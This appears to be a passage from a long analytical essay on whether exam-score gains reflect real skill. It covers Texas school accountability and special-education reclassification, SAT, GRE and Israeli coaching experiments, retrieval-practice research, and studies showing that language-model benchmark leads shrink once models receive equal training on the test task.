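| Outcome | Risk of Low-Performing: all | Risk of Low-Performing: low scorers | Chance of Recognized: all | Chance of Recognized: low scorers |
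|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +0.8 points | +4.7 points | (+0.6 points) | (−0.4 points) |
| Attended a four-year college | +0.6 points | +1.9 points | (−0.7 points) | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +0.37 points | +1.27 points | (−0.28 points) | −0.70 points |
| Annual earnings | (+$141) | +$298 | (−$232) | −$748 |

Where schools were at risk of the lowest rating, low scorers gained about 0.2 standard deviations on the mathematics exam. Only about 10 percent of low scorers across the state attended a four-year college and 5 percent earned a degree, so small absolute gains in attendance and degrees were relative increases that Deming and colleagues put at 19 and 30 percent. These students also earned $298 more, an increase of about 2 percent. Across all students, the earnings effect is under 1 percent and could be due to chance.

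In the main analysis, all of these gains went to low scorers, but that finding depends on the method. When the researchers made a separate prediction for every cohort, so that changes in a school's intake also affected its estimated risk, college attendance rose by 1.4 points among low scorers and 1.0 point among everyone else. The low scorers' gain in the exam pass rate fell from 4.7 points to 1.5. The evidence that students benefited is therefore stronger than the evidence about which students did.

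Another check used schools that one weak group would have put at risk if the group had been large enough to count. The estimated effects there were close to zero, so the benefits are unlikely to have come from something else about schools with weak groups. The records cover only Texas, but students under pressure were no more likely than others to disappear from them.

The schools seem to have responded partly by teaching more mathematics. Students in cohorts at risk of the lowest rating passed an average of 0.06 more of the four mathematics courses from first-year algebra to precalculus. Some evidence suggests the schools also added staff, particularly in remedial classes.

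### Changing who counts

Pressure to earn a Recognized rating brought no overall benefit, and it lowered low scorers' earnings by $748 a year, about 5 percent of what low scorers across the state earned. Schools under this pressure had fewer low scorers, so the effects on low scorers across the two kinds of school roughly cancel out, according to *When Does Accountability Work?*, the researchers' shorter account of the study in Education Next.

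Special education gave these schools an easier way to raise their pass rates. Special education students could take the tenth-grade exam, but their scores did not count towards the school's rating. If 78 of a school's 100 tenth graders passed in 1998, the school could reach the 80 percent needed for Recognized by moving three of the students who failed into special education, because 78 out of 97 is just over 80 percent. A school with 76 passes among 200 tenth graders would also be two points short of its threshold, 40 percent, but it would have to move ten students, and the threshold would rise by five points the following year.

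In the study, schools at risk of the lowest rating averaged 212 students per cohort, and 56 percent of those students had passed eighth-grade mathematics. Schools with a chance of the Recognized rating averaged 114 students per cohort, and 84 percent had passed. In the schools with a chance of Recognized, the pressure made low scorers 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly in special education by tenth grade, compared with a usual rate of 2 percent. As in Chicago, leaving out weak students improved the reported results even if no student answered any better.

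Reclassified students no longer had to pass the exit exam to graduate. Deming and colleagues think these students ended up in easier courses and learned less. They report that the harm to low scorers disappears after controlling for special education status. Reclassification is therefore a likely cause, but it can hardly be the only one. Low scorers in these cohorts passed 0.106 fewer mathematics courses on average. If the loss had fallen entirely on the additional 2.4 percent in special education, each of those students would have lost 4.4 courses, more than the four the study counted. Perhaps schools that were willing to give up on a few weak students also neglected others.

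In 1999 Texas began counting special education students' scores. Choi's *Included To Be Excluded* finds that schools responded by exempting more of these students from the test, starting with those who had scored lowest in the past. For every additional 10 percentage points of students in special education, the share of special education students taking the test fell by 7 to 10 points. Average scores improved among those who still took it, but Choi finds no improvement when following the same students over time.

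The same 10-point difference at a high school lowered special education students' graduation rate by 0.7 points and their employment rate in their late twenties by 1.2 points. Texas banned most of these exemptions in 2001, but it also introduced an alternative test that did not count towards ratings, so schools could still keep weak students' scores out. (The last two cohorts in the study by Deming and colleagues took the exam after the 1999 change, which their description of the rules leaves out.)

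### What a wage can say about a test score

Later earnings are an appealing check on exam scores because a school can't raise them by drilling students for the exam. If students under exam pressure later earned more, they must have gained something that outlasted the exam. But earnings depend on much more than mathematics, so they can't serve as a second test of mathematical skill.

Students needed to pass the exam to graduate, so a student who passed only by memorising question types could get a diploma, go to college and earn more without being any better at mathematics. High school graduation did rise by 0.9 percentage points in cohorts at risk of the lowest rating.

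The coursework results suggest that this is not the full explanation. The extra courses included second-year algebra and precalculus, which went well beyond the exam. When Deming and colleagues controlled for mathematics courses, the effects on degrees and earnings fell almost to zero, and the effect on college attendance fell by half. But students who take more mathematics may also be more ambitious or better supported, and the control would reflect those differences too. Education Next cites earlier estimates that an extra year of mathematics raises earnings by 4 to 8 percent. At that rate, an extra 0.06 of a course would raise earnings by 0.2 to 0.5 percent, a quarter to half of the roughly 1 percent increase the researchers report.

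Even if learning mathematics raised students' earnings, the exam may not have tested the mathematics that mattered. The Houston Press reported that, by the state's specifications, the exit exam covered only the eighth-grade curriculum. On one question, students had to find where two lines crossed, but the lines were already drawn, so they could read the answer off the graph. If students earned more because they had taken precalculus, they gained a real skill that this exam barely measured, and their improved exam scores could still have been partly inflated.

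The size of the pay rise doesn't establish how much of the exam gain was transferable skill and how much was test preparation. Deming and colleagues cite a study in which people who scored 0.1 standard deviations higher on a military aptitude test earned 2 percent more in their late twenties. At that rate, the low scorers' gain of 0.2 standard deviations should have raised their earnings by 4 percent. Their earnings rose by about 2 percent, which would suggest that half of the gain was real. But the diploma may have produced some of that increase, and the margin of error on the earnings estimate runs from under half a percent to almost 4 percent.

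The study also covers only a small part of the "miracle". It compares cohorts under more and less pressure within one system, so it can't measure effects that the system had on every student. Being at risk of the lowest rating raised the pass rate by 0.8 percentage points, while the state's pass rate rose by 21. Some of the statewide rise may have been unrelated to teaching, since an analysis that Deming and colleagues cite found that the test became easier between 1995 and 1998.

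The two main pieces of Texas evidence also concern different scores. Klein and colleagues found inflation in fourth and eighth grade scores, while the benefits to college and earnings followed a tenth-grade exam. The national assessment therefore doesn't show that the high school gains were inflated.

The closest evidence for high schools comes from Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of students who passed all three exit exams rose by 20 percent, yet the share who passed all three parts of a college readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. Texans' SAT mathematics scores also fell relative to the nation's. These comparisons are weaker than they look because the mix of students who take college tests changes over time. If more weak students apply to college, average results can fall even if no one has learned less.

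The Texas results therefore show that the same rating system can produce both real benefits and gaming. They are weaker evidence that both can contribute to the same score, although that seems likely for low scorers in schools at risk of the lowest rating.

### Do later studies agree?

*School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency* (Eren, Figlio and colleagues, 2023) examined schools near the bottom of the rating scale in a Southern state. Students whose school received a lower rating were less likely to be involved in crime as adults, and accountability pressure also made students less likely to rely on welfare. This fits the Texas finding that pressure on schools near the bottom can help, though avoiding crime is even weaker evidence than earnings that someone can do algebra.

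Estimates of the effect of simply having an accountability system are smaller. In the 2021 version of *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, Mansfield and Slichter found that American students gained about 0.02 years of education for each year they spent under such a system. In the version published in 2026, they estimate that a typical system with high-stakes tests in seven grades added 0.1 years. Incomes also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis.

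Mansfield and Slichter also looked for signs of teaching to the test in the jobs people took. If schools had built up mathematics and literacy at the expense of everything else, their students should later have moved into jobs that use more of the tested skills and perhaps less of the others. In 2021 they found virtually no effect on the skills that people's jobs required. In the 2026 version they report some increase in skill level, mostly insignificant, and conclude that the pattern does not support concerns about teaching to the test.

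That is reassuring about skills the tests didn't measure, but less so about the scores. Large and lasting gains in mathematics and literacy should also have moved people towards jobs that use them. If people barely moved towards those jobs, the real gains may have been much smaller than the scores suggested.

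## Coaching for the SAT and other admission tests

Exam pressure in Chicago and Texas affected whole schools, so researchers had to compare schools and years that may also have differed in other ways. Coaching for an admission test is easier to study because it lasts weeks instead of years and researchers can randomly assign students to take the course. Several teams have done this and broadly agree that coaching raises scores modestly, but they have had more trouble establishing what the extra points mean.

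### Three ways to gain 20 points

Samuel Messick was vice president for research at ETS, which produced the SAT. In *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, Messick (1981) distinguished three possible outcomes of coaching. It may improve the ability the test measures, so the score rises to match. It may familiarize students with the test, including how to pace themselves and when to guess, which corrects scores that were too low. Or it may teach tricks for picking answers, which produces scores that are too high.

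Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each score 500 on a section of the SAT, which is scored from 200 to 800, and each scores 520 after coaching. Here, an "accurate" score means one that matches the student's ability.

| Student | What coaching changed | Accurate score before | Accurate score after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ability | 500 | 520 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Familiarity with the test | 520 | 520 | −20 | 0 |
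| Chloe | Tricks | 500 | 500 | 0 | +20 |

Only Ana's gain is transferable, while Ben's and Chloe's are test-specific. A test-specific gain can still produce an accurate score, as Ben's did, though Chloe's did not. Ben's familiarity with the test inflated his score in the strict sense but made it more accurate, as better stamina did for Chicago's readers.

This complicates the use of a second test. If researchers look only at how much of a gain carries over, Ben and Chloe look the same, but their scores on the second test would differ. Ben would have scored 520 on it even before the coaching, provided that its format didn't trouble him too, while Chloe would score 500 both before and after.

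The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) applies the three outcomes to admission decisions. If a college accepts everyone above 510, coaching gets all three students in. Ana deserves her place after coaching, Ben deserved one before it, and only Chloe's acceptance is a mistake. The essay calls research on how often each outcome occurs "conspicuous by its absence".

Messick thought that test-taking tricks played only an incidental part in professionally made tests. He worked for a company that made such tests, so his opinion needs independent support.

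### How much coaching adds

In 1965 the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, put the average gain from coaching at fewer than 10 points. Coaching companies later promised gains of hundreds of points. The Federal Trade Commission investigated those promises in the late 1970s and estimated that the most effective of the schools it studied added 20 to 30 points in both the verbal and mathematics sections.

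But students choose whether to pay for coaching, and those who do may differ from those who don't. When Don Rock reanalysed the Commission's data for ETS, he also used scores from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test. He found that coached students' verbal scores had already been rising faster before coaching began, so part of their later advantage would probably have appeared without coaching.

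Random assignment avoids this problem. *The Effects of Special Instruction for Three Kinds of Mathematics Aptitude Items*, by Pike and Evans, describes one of the first true experiments, which Evans and Pike also reported in 1973. They randomly assigned high school juniors to Saturday classes over seven weeks. Each class concentrated on one of three formats for mathematics questions, and a comparison group studied none of them. The researchers' best estimate of the effect was about 25 points on the SAT's mathematics scale. Students who studied the more complex or unusual formats gained nearly a full standard deviation, but presumably only on questions in those formats, which would make up only part of a real test.

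Pike and Evans concluded that the students had learned a systematic approach to the format and some basic mathematics, so the same classes produced at least two of Messick's outcomes. Even the mathematics may have been narrow, as it can be when schools shift teaching time towards tested skills.

Verbal scores seem harder to raise. Alderman and Powers (1980) worked with secondary schools that already ran preparation programmes. Some schools had more applicants than places, and others could make some students wait, so the researchers could choose at random who went first. The programmes raised verbal scores by between 4 and 16 points.

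A more limited experiment tested familiarity almost by itself. Researchers sent a random sample of candidates advance copies of *Taking the SAT*, a College Board booklet with advice on strategy, a mathematics review and a full practice test. The recipients knew more about when to guess and felt less anxious and more confident. Powers (1981), in *Effects of "Taking the SAT" on Rate of Work and Guessing*, also linked the booklet's instructions to changes in how students guessed and paced themselves.

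The effect on scores is less certain. An article published in 1983 reported a gain of about 8 points in mathematics and no significant effect on verbal scores. But *The Use, Acceptance, and Impact of Taking the SAT* (Powers and Alderman, 1979), which seems to describe the same experiment, reported no effect on any section. The other candidates had received an older, shorter booklet, so the comparison measures only what the longer one added. Many recipients of the longer booklet were nonetheless sure that it had raised their scores.

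The best-known estimates for commercial courses come from *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998), a survey of more than 4,000 people who took the SAT in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended coaching outside school. The paper adjusted in several ways for differences between coached and uncoached students, including their other preparation. Coaching added 6 to 12 points to verbal scores and 13 to 26 to mathematics scores, perhaps a quarter of what the companies claimed. One major company seemed to add 31 to 38 points in mathematics and another only 5 to 17, although the second did slightly better in verbal. The College Board paid for the survey and had an interest in low figures, but the randomised experiments found gains of a similar size.

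Longer courses help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Messick and Ann Jungeblut estimated that the first 20 hours of coaching add about 20 percent of a standard deviation in mathematics, or roughly 20 points, and 12.5 percent in verbal. Doubling those gains would take 120 hours in mathematics and 250 in verbal. This pattern is consistent with students quickly becoming familiar with the test and then slowly improving in ability, but it is weak evidence for that explanation because most kinds of learning slow down.

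Newer research has not found larger coaching effects. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 controlled studies. It excluded surveys like the one by Powers and Rock, as well as SAT studies from before 1978, so its results are a largely separate check on the older estimates. Preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average. The effect for college admission tests was 0.14, or about 14 points on an SAT section, and was not statistically significant. The effect for other tests, many of them tests of English as a foreign language, was 0.41.

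### The GRE questions that were too easy to coach

Researchers found much larger gains on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions. In the late 1970s the GRE added a section on analytical ability, with several new kinds of question. Swinton and Powers designed a brief course for this section and offered it to volunteers at one university. After adjusting for verbal and quantitative scores, they found that the volunteers scored about 66 points higher than other candidates there, on a scale from 200 to 800.

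Since volunteers may be unusually keen, the researchers then ran an experiment. For *Effects of Self-Study of Test Familiarization Materials for the Analytical Section*, Powers and Swinton (1982) mailed practice tests, explanations and suggested strategies to random samples of candidates four to five weeks before the exam. About four hours of study at home raised analytical scores by around 53 points, twice the gain that Evans and Pike got from seven weeks of classes.

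The gains came mainly from two question types, analysis of explanations and logical diagrams. Preparation hardly improved scores on a third, analytical reasoning. Swinton, Wallmark and Wild (1982), in *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types in the Graduate Record Examinations*, found that candidates also did better on the first two types when they met them again later in the same test, but not on reading comprehension, antonyms or ordinary quantitative questions. Candidates probably needed a few attempts to work out what these two types of question required, since they are unlikely to have become much better at reasoning partway through an exam.

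If so, preparation should have made scores more accurate, and there is some evidence that it did. Powers later compared ten groups of candidates who had been randomly assigned different preparation materials. The more time a group spent on the materials, the more closely its members' analytical scores matched their undergraduate grades. Across the ten groups, the correlation between preparation time and the strength of that match was 0.70. Familiarity would explain this well, because when everyone understands the questions, differences in scores depend more on ability and less on who has seen such questions before. Tricks unrelated to ability should not have strengthened the match.

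The GRE's governing board nevertheless dropped both question types in the autumn of 1981. The researchers had been fairly optimistic that self-study could prepare everyone, but the board preferred not to depend on it. This was a sensible precaution even if all the gains were of Ben's kind, because comparisons are fair only if every candidate is familiar with the questions. A prepared candidate's score could be accurate while an equally able but unprepared candidate scored 50 points lower, and a graduate school comparing the two would be misled.

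### Does coaching spoil a test's predictions?

Colleges use admission scores to predict how well applicants will do in their studies, so if coaching raises scores without improving skill, those predictions should become less accurate. *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests* (Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar, 1998) examined this in Israel, where 77 percent of candidates for the national university entrance test were taking coaching courses by 1996. Like the SAT, the test has verbal and quantitative sections, but it also has an English section.

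The participants were 366 students at eight institutes that prepare people for university. All had already taken the entrance test. The researchers randomly assigned about three-quarters to a coaching course and the rest to a control group. The course took about 40 hours, including some work at home, and used mostly real test questions. Students learned, for instance, to sort verbal analogies into about ten types by how the two words were related. Only two of the 24 units dealt with test-taking technique.

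About six weeks after the first test, both groups took a parallel version. The coached students gained 24.5 points and the control group 0.7, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. The effect of coaching was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and larger in the quantitative section than in the verbal one. In English, which the course didn't cover, the difference between the groups was small and not significant. This makes it less likely that the coached group simply tried harder.

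The researchers then compared the scores with students' averages on Israel's matriculation exams, which mostly have open-ended questions, for the 274 students whose marks they had. In the coached group, the correlation between test scores and marks was 0.41 before the course and 0.47 after it. In the control group, it went from 0.55 to 0.60. Neither change was significant, and the increase was about the same in both groups. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar concluded that coaching had not harmed the test's ability to predict marks.

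Correlations are a poor way to detect empty gains, however. If coaching gives every student the same c extra points, then for test scores X and marks Y,

corr(X + c, Y) = corr(X, Y).

Adding c points to every student's score leaves the differences between their scores unchanged, so the correlation would be the same even if c were 200 points gained entirely through test-taking tricks.

Real gains vary from student to student, as they did in this study, but that variation hardly helps to tell genuine skill from gaming. If the gains were worthless and varied at random with a standard deviation of 25 points, the coached group's correlation would fall from 0.41 to about 0.38. The researchers calculated that they had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a change of 0.10 in that group. Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, reached a similar result by simulating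 coaching that taught only tricks. When the share of coached students rose by one percentage point a year, the SAT's ability to predict first-year college grades fell by no more than about 1 percent in ten years.

A better check is prediction bias. Suppose that a university predicts marks from scores with a straight line:

predicted mark = a + b × score.

If coaching adds points without adding ability, coached students will get lower marks than uncoached students with the same scores. The line that predicts marks from scores will then overpredict the coached students' marks, even if they all gained the same number of points.

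Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar also made this comparison. They found no significant difference between the lines for coached and uncoached students and concluded that the test was not biased against the uncoached. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because a large empty gain would have shown up here. But the gain was only 24 points. In their data, each point on the test went with about 0.062 of a mark, so a completely empty gain would have made the predictions for coached students about 1.5 marks too high.

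The published averages suggest an error of nearly that size. After the course, the coached group was 46.6 points ahead of the control group on the test, which should have put it 2.9 marks ahead on the matriculation exams. It was only about 1.45 marks ahead, so the line overpredicted its marks by about 1.4, with a margin of error of roughly 2.1 either way. That result is consistent with the gain being either wholly empty or wholly real. The study would have needed about four times as many students to detect an error of 1.5 marks reliably.

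Two features of the study could also have made a real gain in skill look like a gain in test scores alone. Students had earned some of their matriculation marks before they entered the institutes, so the course could not have raised those. The researchers also offered the control group the same course after the second test. If the course taught something useful, it may have improved the control students' later marks too, without affecting the test scores in the comparison.

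Other research doesn't settle the matter. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar cite a 1965 study by Marron in which long preparatory programmes for military academies and selective colleges raised scores by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Students from the programmes with the largest gains did worse in college, on average, than their scores predicted. In 1986 Jones compared 2,127 coached medical students with as many uncoached ones and found that the coached students did no worse in medical school, on average, than their scores predicted. But Jones didn't report whether the coaching had raised their scores, and if it hadn't, we wouldn't expect their scores to overpredict their performance.

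For an admissions office, the possible error of 1.5 marks is small. Individual students' marks in the Israeli study typically differed from the prediction by seven or eight marks, so the error would matter mainly to applicants close to the cut-off. But the study is less informative about what coaching teaches than its conclusion suggests.

### Can practice questions teach?

Working through old test questions can be a good way to learn, even though it looks like pure test preparation. Psychologists use the term "retrieval practice" for trying to recall something from memory. In many experiments, people who take a test on material they have studied remember it better later than people who spend the same time restudying it. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites Rowland's meta-analysis of 61 studies, which found an average advantage of 0.50 standard deviations over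 restudying.

Avvisati and Borgonovi (2020), in *Learning Mathematics Problem Solving through Test Practice*, give the two main explanations for why test practice works. One is that searching for an answer strengthens the mental routes to it and activates related knowledge, so a harder search helps more. The other is that practice exercises the same mental processes as the later test, so it should help most when the two tests are alike. Without corrections, a student who picks a wrong option on a multiple-choice question may go on remembering it.

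Practice is of little use to anyone except the test taker unless it also helps with questions that were not practised. In a meta-analysis of 122 experiments with just over 10,000 participants, Pan and Rickard (2018) found that retrieval practice improved performance on new tasks by 0.40 standard deviations compared with restudying. The benefit carried over best between question formats and from memorised facts to questions that required applying them or drawing inferences. It was weakest for problems involving worked examples and for material that people had studied but not practised recalling.

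Most of this transfer is to closely related questions. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* gives the example of neuroscience students who practised filling in the name of the chemical that certain nerve fibres release, and who also did better when the exam left out the type of fibre instead. Benefits in unrelated subjects are rare. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* (Opitz and Kubik, 2024) notes that there is much less evidence for complex material than for simple word lists. Admission tests mostly call for reasoning with knowledge built up over years, so the laboratory results may overstate what a practice SAT can teach.

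Avvisati and Borgonovi's own experiment is closer to an admission test. They used the 2012 round of PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 32 countries. All the students first sat a two-hour paper test with a randomly assigned amount of mathematics (half an hour, an hour or an hour and a half) and spent the rest of the time on reading and science. Later, usually the same day, 19,355 of them took a computer test of new mathematics problems. Students who had more mathematics in the first test did slightly better on the second, although nobody had told them which answers were right. A separate group of 19,481 students took a test of general problem-solving instead, and the extra mathematics made no difference to their results.

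All the students had spent the same time taking a test, so general test-taking practice can't explain the gain in mathematics. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to PISA's style of mathematics question, because both tests consisted of word problems in similar formats. But the students had to solve problems they had not seen before, so at least part of the gain probably reflected real mathematical skill.

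Coaching studies offer less support for practice tests. Powers and Swinton found that extra test practice was one of the more effective parts of their GRE materials. But in Hao and colleagues' meta-analysis, programmes with timed practice tests raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for programmes without them. The difference was not significant, and the programmes differed in many other ways.

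Hao and colleagues also looked at whether preparation improved scores on other tests in the same subject. One study, for instance, tested whether a course for the English test IELTS improved results on an English placement test. The average effect across studies was 0.06 standard deviations, which suggests that little of what students gain from preparation transfers. But only four studies had measured transfer, and their results are also compatible with a true effect of 0.2.

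Programmes that taught test-taking skills raised scores by 0.35 standard deviations, while those that didn't raised them by 0.05. This suggests that much of the gain came from familiarity or tricks, but it doesn't show which. Hao and colleagues counted both time management and eliminating wrong answers as test-taking skills. Better time management may only correct a score that was too low, while eliminating wrong answers can make a score too high.

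## Language models trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses

Researchers can give many language models the same preparation and then test them all again, as long as the models are free to download. Researchers who study coaching can't do this with every applicant in a country. A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next from a huge body of text. Developers compare models on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks, and they know in advance what the popular benchmarks look like.

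In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training "training on the test task". This differs from contamination, where the benchmark's own questions get into the training data. A developer can teach to the test without breaking any rule, for example by training a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions, none of them from the benchmark.

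Developers train models on benchmark-like tasks in several ways. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed examples of instructions and good responses into the general text the models first learned from. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixes led to better benchmark results, which can favour test-like text even if nobody means to add any. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method. A classifier ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and the developer keeps only the top tenth of the text.

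### Newer models against older ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues focused on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, and people usually read its scores as a measure of knowledge. GSM8K contains school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

The researchers tested 56 base models, which have had general training but no later tuning as chatbots. Developers trained them between March 2021 and June 2024, so the results describe models much weaker than today's. The researchers split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to mention the practices above in their reports.

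Newer models might do better simply because their developers spent more computing power on them. The researchers estimated that power as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it comes to 7.2 × 10²³, nearly as much. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

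A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its computing power and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU. Up to a threshold, cₑ, models do no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. The last term, ε, is noise.

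The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model further training, called fine-tuning, on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each benchmark and not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, and some that had scored at about chance level improved by more than ten points.

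The near-zero result is more certain for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related analysis with a slightly different equation, the standard error of the remaining gap was 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K, so the newer models could still lead by up to about 6 points on GSM8K.

The training may also have suited the older models better. Several newer models got worse at first, and the researchers had to retrain them more gently. To check, they tried five training speeds on MMLU and used the best one for each newer model, while the older models kept their original settings. The result changed from a half-point lead for the older models to a half-point lead for the newer ones.

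### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task caused the lead, researchers should be able to reproduce it on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. A slightly larger lead is reasonable, since every copy had received the training and some of the newer models may not have. When the researchers gave both groups further training, the difference fell to about 0.6 points.

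They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only computing power and accuracy. It was right 65 percent of the time with MMLU scores and 74 percent with GSM8K scores. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right 52 or 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

This shows that task training is enough to produce such a lead, though something else could have produced the real one. A further experiment tests the cause more directly by changing the format of the test. It used ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Both offer four possible answers to each question. In the standard version, called a "cloze" test, the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each answer separately, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists all four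 answers together and the model has to pick one.

The researchers ran ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU both ways. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in points, with brackets around gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Format | Gap as released | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 | (0.5) |
| MMLU | Cloze | (0.8) | – |
| ARC | Cloze | (0.1) | – |
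| ARC | Multiple choice | 12.0 | (1.4) |
| HellaSwag | Cloze | (1.2) | – |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11.4 | (0.9) |

The questions and answers are the same in both formats, so a model that knew more should have done better in both. The newer models did better only when they chose from a list. Memorised test answers should also have helped in both formats, so they are an unlikely explanation unless a model had memorised only the letters of the correct options.

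### A real skill, but a different one

Choosing from a list takes some ability. Small models tend to pick option A whatever the question, and a model that always picked A would score about 25 percent on MMLU however much it knew. Overcoming that habit is a real improvement that helps on more than one benchmark. The newer models were better at multiple choice on ARC and HellaSwag as well as MMLU, and practice on MMLU-style questions closed the gap between older and newer models on all three.

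The skill carries over less well when the format changes a little. Practice with four-option questions seems to prepare models only partly for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Newer models led older ones on it by 3.6 points, and training all the models equally on mostly four-option questions cut that lead by a third, to 2.4 points. When the researchers reduced the same questions to four options, the training cut the lead by two-thirds, from 4.9 points to 1.6.

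Skill at a test format therefore carries over to other tests built in a similar way, and it is valuable to someone who wants a model to take multiple-choice exams. But people read MMLU as a test of knowledge, and the cloze results give little sign that newer models knew more than older ones with the same computing power.

The older models are like Ben, the student who was unfamiliar with the SAT. Their MMLU scores understated their knowledge, and the extra training corrected this. The newer models' earlier preparation had probably already corrected their scores in the same way. The mistake was comparing prepared models with unprepared ones, as a graduate school might have done with GRE candidates.

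The effect of practicing the task is clearest in the smallest models. Without extra training, older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until the computation used to train them reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations, after which scores climbed quickly. Researchers call such a sudden improvement "emergence" and have often treated it as the arrival of a new ability. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twentieth of the original. Some of the smaller models apparently contained relevant knowledge that they couldn't express in the required format.

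GSM8K is harder to interpret because its questions aren't multiple-choice, and practising on 600,000 mathematics problems trains the target skill itself. If one class has studied fractions and another hasn't, a month of lessons might bring them level, but only the first class could do fractions beforehand. The GSM8K result shows that older models could catch up, but much of the newer models' 19-point lead may still have been a real ability to solve school word problems.

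The same doubt applies to results on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The newer models led by 1.6 points before the equal training and by 1.3 points after it, and the lead stayed statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the lead remained because their training problems used too little of the mathematical notation in MATH. The newer models may also have been better at hard mathematics.

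### What equal training can hide

The main objection to training all models before comparing them is that most users won't train a model before using it. Someone who wants a word problem solved today benefits from whatever a model can already do. Comparing models after equal training gives a model no credit for skills that others could learn quickly, just as an employer who judged only potential would see no difference between an experienced electrician and a bright apprentice.

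Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and do not want to ban it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't forbid the practice, and other athletes took it up. The researchers argue for equal training because developers rarely use base models as they are. If a model will get more training anyway, its score before that training is a poor guide.

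That answer is good for base models but weaker for chatbots, which many people use as released. The researchers found the same pattern in 36 chat and instruction-following models. Newer ones led older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and equal training reduced those leads to 0.1 and 2.7. But a user who never retrains a chatbot still benefits from the original 15-point lead on GSM8K if the skill carries over to the user's own problems.

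Comparing models trained with equal computing power also leaves out one kind of progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of computing power to train, but it has about a ninth as many parameters. It therefore takes much less computing power to run, and θ doesn't measure that improvement.

Two of the three researchers have since moved towards the objectors. With Guanhua Zhang, they proposed a general method called "train-before-test". In the 2025 version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they wrote that users usually specialise a model for their own purposes, which makes results from direct testing "irrelevant, anyway". In the 2026 version, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt dropped that remark, distinguished a model's performance from its potential, and recommended measuring both. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings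 Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) explains the difference in terms of what a user needs: direct testing identifies the model that works best immediately, while train-before-test identifies the one likely to adapt best to new data.

When a model leads a benchmark because it was trained on the kind of task the benchmark uses, that lead can be useful to one person and misleading to another, and neither can tell which it is from a single score.

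### Do rankings agree better after equal training?

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each of these on the same benchmark's test questions. They checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

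Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ. Take every possible pair of models and see whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 with direct testing to 0.76 after equal training, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked differently fell from 24 to 12 percent on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It also improved among benchmarks of the same subject, which one would expect to agree well from the start. For example, agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

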